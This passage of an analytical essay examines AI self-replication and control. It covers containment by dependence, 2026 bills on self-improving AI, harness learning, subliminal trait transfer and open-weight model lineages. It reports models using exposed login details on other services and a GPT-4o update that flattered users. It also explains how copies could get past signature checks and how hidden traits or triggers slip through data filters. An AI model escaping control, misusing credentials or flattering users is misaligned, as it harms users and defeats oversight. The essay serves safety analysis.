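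This rule does nothing about stolen accounts. Mondaq (2026) reports that OpenAI later found its models had used publicly exposed login details on other services. An agent that takes over someone else's cloud account does not need to buy anything, and the account's named owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

Together these measures would make unauthorised copying harder on cooperating companies' computers. They don't have to stop every copy, because the copies will eventually die out if each leaves fewer than one successor on average. But people who want to run an unsigned model will use computers that don't check signatures, and a system that gets onto those computers faces none of these limits.

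### Replicators that depend on people

Researchers in two other fields have tried to make replicators depend on something that only people supply. A replicator keeps this dependence wherever it goes, whereas a check on a server applies only to that server.

#### Nanotechnology

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers proposed molecular machines that would build products atom by atom and also build copies of themselves. Critics feared machines that would multiply without end. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, responded with guidelines, including a version published in 2000. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discouraged evolution within manufacturing systems that replicate themselves and suggested several safeguards:

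- dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature
- dependence on broadcast instructions in order to replicate
- end dates programmed into devices
- audit trails for replication
- encryption that would scramble a device's entire blueprint if copying introduced an error

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed the broadcast idea. In his design, a central computer sends instructions to a large number of simple devices, none of which stores a full description of itself. Merkle put the description of one proposed assembler at about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. If that description stays in the central computer, all copying stops when the broadcast does. The design also removes heredity, because a damaged device has no altered description to pass on.

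Nobody has built a machine of this kind, so the guidelines have no record of success or failure. But an agent that relies on a hosted model already works in a similar way. It may copy its prompt and tools to other machines, but every copy still needs the provider's model to act intelligently. The provider can make all the copies useless at once by refusing their requests, as long as it can recognise those requests and the copies can't switch to another model.

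#### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Biologists have built and tested a dependence like this in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Two 2015 papers in *Nature* describe strains that need a synthetic amino acid, a protein building block not found in their surroundings. The researchers changed essential genes so that the bacteria can't make working versions of certain proteins without it. If people stop supplying the amino acid, the bacteria die or stop growing.

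Mandell and colleagues, in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential enzymes for this purpose and detected no escapes with their best strains, which puts the escape rate below about 2.2 per trillion cells. Rovner and colleagues, in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, detected no escapes among about 100 billion cells of their best strains over seven days on plates and 20 days in liquid.

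The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a much looser standard of one escape per 100 million cells. The table applies all three figures to the trillion or so cells in a litre of dense culture.

| Standard or strain | Escape rate | Escapes to expect in a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| NIH standard | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| Rovner and colleagues' best strains | None in about 100 billion cells | No more than about 10 |
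| Mandell and colleagues' best strains | Below 2.2 in a trillion | No more than about 2 |

The last two rows reflect how many cells the researchers could test, so they don't show which strain is safer. Both teams found that adding more dependences made escape much rarer. If two safeguards fail independently, each in one cell in a million, both fail in one cell in a trillion.

This is the best evidence that people can build replicators that stay dependent, and AI developers can learn from how the researchers tested it. The NIH standard is numerical, so a laboratory can check it by spreading billions of cells on plates without the nutrient and counting the colonies that grow. To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent attempts an unauthorised copy less than once in 100 million tasks, a developer would need about 300 million realistic trials with no attempts. No regulator has set such a standard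 for AI, and testing it would be far more expensive than testing bacteria.

The comparison also makes AI look easier to contain than it is in one respect. The bacteria could escape only through random mutation or by picking up genes from other microbes, while a capable agent could look for a way around its dependence. Mandell and colleagues criticised older containment methods because organisms could get the missing nutrient from their environment. The same problem applies to a model that needs only a general-purpose computer, since those are everywhere. Developers could encrypt weights so that only approved chips could read them, but someone who obtained an unencrypted copy could run it without those chips.

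### The law at the end of 2026

Several documents deal with AI that copies itself, and politicians in Britain and the United States have proposed laws against superintelligence or self-improving AI. These documents and proposals cover different things, although news reports often treat them as one campaign.

| Document | Unauthorised copying | Self-improvement | Superintelligence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
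| Beijing statement on red lines (2024) | Rejects it | Rejects it without human approval | Not covered as such | Scientists' statement |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | An example of a possible red line | Included in the same example | Not a separate example | Public appeal |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A risk to assess | A risk to assess | Not covered as such | Voluntary code |
| Khanna's bill | Controls on models escaping from laboratories | Banned until safeguards exist | Not mentioned in reports of the summary | Announced in September 2026 |
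| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Banned as a warning sign of superintelligence | Banned | In committee in autumn 2026 |
| UK private member's bill | Not among its four named precursor skills | Largely autonomous AI research banned | Banned | Introduced in September 2026 without government support |

#### Red lines and the EU code

The clearest clause on replication comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under their Beijing statement of March 2024, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so changing a few weights would not exempt a copy. The words "should be able to" make this a rule about capability, which is much harder to meet than a rule about what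 a system does.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits on AI by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. More than 200 public figures signed it, but it doesn't bind any government.

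The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) matters more in practice, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories have to assess the risk of losing control, which includes considering whether a model can self-replicate. The code doesn't prohibit that ability, but a company that finds it in a model has to judge whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

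#### The American bills

The Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Democratic US Representative Ro Khanna, comes closest to Rana and Singh's conditions. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the bill from a published account of Khanna's summary. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, meaning that each version helps to build a better one, and models that change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

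The agency would license the training and deployment of models, place independent auditors in every leading laboratory and regulate advanced chips. It would also add controls to stop models escaping and moving around the internet, the plan's closest provision to a ban on replication. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. Stan had not seen the bill, and the reported summary doesn't settle the question of sub-agents. Much would depend on the exact definition of an escape.

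Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to match human abilities. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

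The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention replication, but it states that the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the agency could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or made inoperative. The bill therefore includes correction as well as prevention.

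The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. President Donald Trump opposes the approach. The day before the bill was introduced, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence rather than restrict it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

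A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, does not include a ban. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let NIST, the US standards agency, see how far AI is training and improving other AI. That could supply some of the evidence needed for a good definition, since regulators now have little independent information about how laboratories use AI to build AI.

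#### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced ControlAI's bill in September 2026. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's draft lists cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology as precursor skills.

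Self-replication isn't one of the four skills, though ministers could add it by regulation. Acquiring money comes close, because it means obtaining enough to pay for infrastructure or services without meaningful human direction, and a system would need a similar skill to pay for its own copies.

The draft's rules on AI research are clearer about programs that write their successors. They ban work towards AI that conducts AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the system determines or strongly influences the goals or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Under these rules, a program could write parts of its successor if people approved each main step. It couldn't lawfully run the whole cycle alone, even if it never made an unauthorised copy.

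The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that private members' bills rarely do, because Parliament gives them so little time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support this one but is exploring narrower measures on national security.

### The trouble with broad definitions

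A ban on dangerous capabilities can cover systems that millions of people already use. Del Schlangen makes this argument against the Sanders and Casar bill in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

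When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both are on the bill's list of banned abilities, so Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already developed. He adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

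The sponsors could reply that they want to halt advanced AI development, so a law that affects current systems is working as intended. That reply is fair for systems still in the laboratory but weaker for the ban on possession, which could make users of an existing model offenders. The word "greatly" is also open to dispute. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great", but says that the bill's separate reference to automating research needs no such qualifier.

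The British draft has a similar problem. It counts work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for an individual. Good intentions are no defence, and a security company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks with their permission would be improving much the same skill as a criminal would.

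A ban on systems "capable of" self-replication would also depend on how the law defined "capable". If it meant passing more than half of AISI's component tests, the ban would have applied to leading models in 2025. If it meant completing the whole process in real conditions, AISI's caveat suggests that few or none of those models would have qualified. Legislators would have to choose between a rule that bans useful products and one that takes effect when a system is nearly able to escape.

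A ban on unauthorised copying mostly avoids this choice, because it depends on whether the copying is permitted, not on what the system is able to do. A company could use a very capable coding agent as long as the agent's copies stayed within approved limits. Such a ban would be much easier to accept than a ban on self-improvement or superintelligence. It would also protect against less, since a single dangerous system that never copied itself would remain legal.

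No national ban can control copies in other countries. The British government made this point when it rejected a separate House of Lords proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain can't "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is a poor reason to leave British data centres without an emergency switch, but the lack of control over other countries does limit what a replication ban could achieve. If 50 countries enforced the ban strictly and one did not, an escaped model could run in that one and still reach the other 50 over the internet.

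## What do frozen weights and slow updates prevent?

Even without unauthorised copying, a model's authorised copies can change over time and pass on their changes. Developers can limit this by freezing the weights while the model is in use and replacing the model less often.

### Why copies of frozen weights are exact

A model's weights are a file, which computers can copy exactly. Copying errors do happen, but a checksum catches them. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code. The chance that a random error leaves the code unchanged is one in 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

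Copying frozen weights adds practically no variation. If hardware flipped one bit in every million billion it copied, about one in 125 copies of a terabyte of weights would contain an error, and a server that compares checksums would reject the faulty copy and make another. A human child, by contrast, is born with dozens of new mutations.

A checksum can verify the stored weights file, but it doesn't check the weights of a running instance. A fault in a chip's memory could alter one instance's weights after loading, but the instance can't pass on that change if every new instance starts from the stored file. Similarly, a mutant cell halfway up the colonic crypt is usually shed before it can establish a lasting lineage.

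Instances with identical weights can still give different answers, because most systems choose each word partly at random. Those differences disappear when the conversation ends, unless something stores them.

### What changes around the weights

An agent usually consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with information and carries out its actions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides the contents of a harness into memory (such as past conversations), skills (such as tools and code the model can call) and protocols (such as system prompts and rule files). *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) also includes the controllers that direct the flow of work. All of these can change while the weights stay frozen, and operators can copy them into other agents as a template.

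Developers can change the weights a model runs on without editing the original file. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to make an adapter, they leave each large matrix of weights, W, unchanged and train two thin matrices, B and A. The model then runs on W plus a multiple of BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), they train about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The original file still passes its checksum, so a server that checked only that file would accept any adapter.

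#### Continual Harness

The system that Rana and Singh cite as a warning shows how much an agent can change around a frozen model. Karten (2026), in *Continual Harness*, describes the four parts that its agent edits while it works:

- a system prompt containing its current strategy, planned experiments and known mistakes
- a memory of facts and possible rules, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5
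- skills, which are short Python programs it can reuse
- sub-agents for specialised tasks

A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the record of the agent's actions at regular intervals and whenever the agent finishes a level or loses a game, then rewrites all four parts. In early tests on two Pokémon games, the agent started with no memories or ready-made tools and reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as one with a hand-built harness.

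Karten and his co-workers then tested Continual Harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover each game's rules. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 20.54% and cost $774. Hermes, another agent running on the same model, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions, while Hermes mostly wrote single-use code and used only 0.07% of its tool calls to save skills or memories.

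The comparison is informative, but each agent played each game only once, and the agents had different stopping rules. Continual Harness gave up on a game when it needed more than five times as many actions as a human on a level, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions. Some of the difference in cost therefore comes from the stopping rules, though giving up early is unlikely to have raised Continual Harness's score.

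The four parts persisted from level to level, but the agent began each game without prior information. Only one agent was changing, so there was no population for selection to act on.

#### From one session to the next

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which such changes can reach later agents. Some entries in its harness last for one session, while others remain available to later sessions if the agent or user explicitly requests it. The software keeps earlier versions and can roll back to them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives agents with frozen weights a shared memory and tells them to save lessons so that "future agents handle similar requests better".

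Agents can pass on mistakes in the same way. A customer-service agent might conclude from two cases that anyone who mentions a lawyer should get a refund, and later agents would find this rule in their memory. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) warns that an overgeneralised lesson can persist and mislead future instances. The agents in *Learning on the Job* also report which stored lessons were relevant. If the software retrieved highly rated lessons more often and copied them to more agents, selection would act on the lessons.

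*Self-Harness* (2026) comes closer to deliberate breeding. An agent looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small changes to its own harness and keeps a change only if tests show that it hasn't made performance worse. The researchers tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness did better than the initial one in all nine combinations. The largest relative gain was 132%, which would raise a pass rate of 20% to about 46%. The models' weights did not change, just as they did not when wrong answers evolved in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

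A freeze meant to stop selection therefore has to include the harness and any adapters. Memory is the hardest part to freeze, just as it is the hardest to sign. If an operator deletes it after each task or stops agents from adding to it, the agents lose much of their ability to learn from their work.

### What a model passes to its successor

Freezing a model's weights doesn't stop its developer from using its output to train the next model. For example, the records that *Prime Agent* keeps of its own work can serve as training data for later models. Lessons that began as text in a harness could then enter those models' weights.

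OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless habit that outlasted the model in which it began. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was trained with a reward signal that happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

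The habit also appeared in other modes. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with that personality.

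#### Traits that filters can't see

OpenAI could search its data for goblins. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that contain no mention of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves, for example, cats.
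2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The filter in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments removed 23% to 38% of the answers, and each student model trained on 10,000 of the rest. Students often acquired the teacher's preference. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but appeared for only some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Later experiments have also transferred capabilities and hidden triggers, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes.

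In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or closely match in behaviour. A simplified version of their proof shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from weights w, and let a small change t give the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are w + t. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jt, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of the output to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJt. The overlap between that step and t is

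tᵀJᵀJt = |Jt|²

If a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, imitation never pushes it in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, even on inputs unrelated to the trait. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its outputs respond differently to changes in its weights.

#### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on filtered numbers generated by this teacher. They trained each later generation, also a fresh copy, on the previous student's numbers. In response to a set of questions about choosing an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original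 model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

After the first step, the rate fell by about 10% per generation, so inheritance alone didn't make the trait spread. But anything that raised the rate by about 11% per generation, such as a reward that slightly favoured owls, would have offset the loss.

Testers could also have missed the trait if they left out Qwen's standard system prompt, which all the students had trained with. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. Measurements of the models' internal activity still detected part of the teacher's change. An ordinary inspector couldn't easily repeat those measurements, because Vo and colleagues built them from teachers they knew had the trait.

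These figures probably overstate how well a typical trait survives. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter, which removed more than 97% of the answers from two other teachers.

#### How general is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the system prompt. In one test, student models named wolves in 50% of answers with the prompt they had trained on but in 13% without a prompt. The original model named wolves in 9%.

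In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. The table gives their results for students trained on number sequences, compared with control students whose teachers had no added preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
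|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two model families, Qwen and OLMo. After training on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, Qwen named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before. Transfer may not strictly require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one.

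Transfer is strongest between models built from the same base, and developers often build a new version from the same base as the last one. They could weaken this form of heredity by using training data from an unrelated model or from people, and this looks more reliable than filtering. But most of the experiments involve harmless preferences in small models, so nobody yet knows how well a dangerous trait would pass between large ones.

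### How often should models change?

Suppose an unwanted trait appears in 1% of answers, and each update makes it 5% more common because users or tests slightly favour it. After three years, it would appear in 5.8% of answers with monthly updates, but only 1.2% with yearly updates.

This assumes that each update changes the model by the same amount, whereas a developer that updates once a year will probably change more each time. But many small steps can achieve much more than one large step. If a developer tests 120 candidates in a year, with scores that vary randomly around the current version's, the best will be about 2.6 standard deviations ahead. If the developer instead tests ten a month and builds each month's candidates from the previous winner, the gain is about 1.5 standard deviations a month and about 18 over the year, provided the candidates keep varying as much as they did at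 first. The same calculation applies to a trait that the tests reward by mistake.

The effect of selection depends on how many rounds take place, not on how many updates are released publicly. A developer that releases one update a year could still run 12 rounds internally and publish only the last winner. Limiting only how often developers release updates would delay people's exposure to the result but do little to change it.

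Slow updates also delay repairs. If people discover faults at random times and the developer repairs them only in scheduled updates, the average wait is about two weeks with monthly updates and six months with yearly ones. A fault discovered just after a yearly update could go unrepaired for almost a year.

But updates also introduce faults. The table assumes that each update brings one new fault, which lasts until the next update unless the developer can make an urgent repair within five days.

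| Schedule | New faults per year | How long each lasts | Total time with a fault per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, no urgent repairs | 12 | 1 month | 12 months |
| Yearly, no urgent repairs | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Monthly, with urgent repairs | 12 | 5 days | 60 days |
| Yearly, with urgent repairs | 1 | 5 days | 5 days |

Without urgent repairs, users of this model spend as much time with a fault under yearly updates as under monthly ones. With urgent repairs, yearly updates reduce that time by more than 90%. This advantage disappears if a yearly update contains 12 times as many changes and introduces 12 times as many faults.

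### Separating repairs from new capabilities

A developer could therefore allow urgent repairs at any time and new capabilities only in scheduled updates. A workable rule might treat three kinds of change differently:

- **Rollback:** Staff may restore an earlier approved version immediately. This adds no new variant, because that version has already passed review.
- **Restriction:** Staff may block a tool or add a warning to the system prompt immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless reviewers approve it.
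- **Retraining:** Staff must show that the new weights repair the fault and do not score higher on a fixed set of capability tests. If the scores rise, the new version waits for the next scheduled update.

The rule would be easy to abuse if developers could decide what counts as a repair. A company could call a model's poor coding a fault and release a better coding model as the repair. To prevent this, the rule would need a list of qualifying harms written in advance, and someone outside the product team to decide whether a case qualified.

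New capabilities could also arrive in small steps. If each repair can raise test scores by 1%, 50 repairs could raise them by 64%. Reviewers should therefore compare each repaired version with the last one that had a full review, not with the previous repair. They would still struggle to detect small gains, because on a 1,000-question test, a model that answers about 80% correctly can score 2.5 percentage points higher or lower by chance.

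A rule that covered only weights would also let developers add capabilities through prompts and tools, as the gains in *Self-Harness* suggest. The restrictions would need checking too, because a line added to a system prompt can give an agent a new method as well as forbid an old one.

Urgent repairs have risks even when nobody abuses the rule. Staff test them less, and a repair that restores an older version may remove a recent security fix. An attacker who knew of the old weakness could try to provoke a rollback. Reviewers would have to withdraw approval from versions that were no longer safe to restore.

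### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make such a repair in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The change came partly from what OpenAI rewarded. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison,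 2025).

OpenAI's tests then favoured the same fault. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, but their ratings were the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem. Other tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

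The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback was complete for free users by April 29, with paying users to follow later that day. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

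#### What prevention would have changed

Freezing the weights during use would not have prevented the fault in GPT-4o, because it came from retraining between versions. Keeping the old version for longer would have postponed it. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in the year since its launch, so a yearly schedule would have given such faults fewer chances to appear.

But a yearly update that went through the same tests could have had the same flaw, and it might have been harder to diagnose. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A yearly update would probably contain more changes than a monthly one, and so more possible interactions. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, before counting larger combinations. Slower updates would have helped most if OpenAI had limited the changes in each update and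 used the extra time to investigate its testers' doubts.

Starting with a small group of users is often a good precaution, but it did little here because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. Leaving the thumbs-up signal out of training would have directly removed one likely cause, though OpenAI would also have lost information it says is often useful.

#### What correction achieved

OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because it was easy to notice, and because the company controlled the copies in ChatGPT and still had the previous version. The change to the system prompt reduced the harm before the rollback was ready. But neither step could undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

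The suddenness of the change probably helped too. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of 12 updates, users might have complained less, and restoring the previous version would have undone only the last small change.

The rollback also left in place the process that had produced the fault. OpenAI therefore added tests for sycophancy, said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a launch even when user tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also concluded that no launch is really small, which is a good argument against letting minor updates skip review.

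## How do open weights and decentralised deployment change the comparison?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled every copy that ChatGPT used. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the file, run as many instances as their hardware allows, fine-tune the model, merge it with another (for example, by averaging the two sets of weights) and publish the result.

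### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of an open-weight model can repair a fault only by publishing a new version and hoping people install it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back all the existing copies once the public can download the weights.

Suppose 100,000 people run a model and 95% of them install a repair within a month. That is an excellent result if the fault harms the people who run the model, since they want it gone. But the repair may achieve nothing if the fault is that the model helps people break into computers. If 200 people use it for that, all of them could be among the 5,000 who keep the old version, and they can go on copying it.

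The limits on copying and variation also become much less effective. Whoever runs a copy can ignore an expired signature, retrain frozen weights or update the model as often as they like. A ban on self-replication would still apply in law, but enforcing it would require finding each operator who broke it.

Some control remains because open deployment still depends partly on central services. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, since major research organisations, universities and companies distribute their models through it. If Hugging Face deletes a model's page, the model becomes harder for new users to get, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. The largest open models also need specialised chips, so checks by cloud companies would still catch some of the people who want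 to run them.

### What the Hugging Face family trees show

Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023. About two years later, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected records of 1.86 million for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Developers who upload a modified model can tag it with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to link each model to its parent.

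The resulting family trees vary greatly in size and shape. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models over five generations. The original has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and 13 compressed to store each weight with fewer bits. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Many other trees consist mostly of one popular model and its direct children, but some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

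The traits in this research come from text about the models. They include each model's licence, languages, task and model card, the document in which developers describe the model. Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights or test how the models behaved.

Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and ten of them change at random in each of two children. Each child still shares 90 traits with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other. If the same ten traits change in the same way in both children, they share all 100 with each other and 90 with the parent. The developers who modify a given model must therefore tend to change its recorded traits in the same direction.

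| Trait | Usual direction of change from parent to child | How strong the pattern is |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" terms that derivatives must keep | 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering |
| Language | From many languages to a few, mostly English | The drift towards English is overwhelming |
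| Documentation | From long, purpose-written cards to short or automatic ones | The child's card is about half as long on average |
| Task | From basic processing of text or speech, through generating text, to classification | 23% of children have a different task, and 95% of the changes fit a single ordering |

The change in licences matters most for control. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the agreement. When developers change this licence, the most common replacements are Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such conditions. If 15% of licences change in each generation, 44% of lineages will still have the original one after five generations. Relabelling a model doesn't necessarily free anyone from the original terms, but later users may never learn of them. Thinner documentation would also make it harder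 to keep the lineage records that Rana and Singh want.

People made these copies. The family trees are good evidence of descent with modification on a very large scale, but they contain no evidence of self-replication.

These trends don't demonstrate selection either. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that pressures from the market and from developers' habits explain them. Fine-tuning software could also produce some of them by filling in default tags and a standard card, and about 30% of modified models have cards labelled as automatically generated. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to show that models with a certain trait have more descendants than otherwise similar models without it, which they can't do by counting how often the trait changes between parent and child.

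The records also leave out relationships that nobody tagged. Two sizes of the same model, such as the Qwen1.5 versions with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights, count as founders of separate families even though one company built both.

### Ecology or many breeders?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think open weights undermine the comparison with domestication. In a passage Boudry quotes from their April paper, they object that he and Friederich mostly assume central control over copying and variation. With open weights and shared agent templates, copying is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. To them, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

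Boudry answers that selection is still breeding when many people do it separately. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme, and their crops and dogs came from many separate choices, often unconscious ones. He adds that people bred dogs in many different directions, and that AI breeders with different aims are similarly less likely to produce one dominant type of AI, such as a selfish and power-hungry one.

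The website Picbreeder gives his argument some support. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the site's users had no shared objective and chose images they found interesting, from which new images evolved. Over many generations, this produced faces, animals, vehicles and skulls.

But Picbreeder's users didn't all need their images to do well on the same test, whereas many people who modify AI models want some of the same things. Different aims prevent convergence only on traits people disagree about. Dog breeders, for example, made dogs very different in size and shape but nearly always wanted them tame around people. Similarly, in the Hugging Face records, thousands of developers with different purposes still moved licences, languages and documentation in the same directions. If most of them also preferred models that refused fewer requests, specialised models could become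 very varied and still converge on weak safeguards.

Boudry's argument also concerns what the typical AI will be like, but a rare type could do most of the damage. Suppose 10,000 groups modify open models, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of producing a dangerous version. On average, two groups would produce one, and the chance that at least one group does is 86%, however varied the other models are. Human Progress cites pit bulls and rottweilers, which people selected for aggression towards other animals, as evidence that the results of domestication depend on what breeders want. That is true, but when a model's weights are open, nobody can choose who modifies it and so acts as its breeder.

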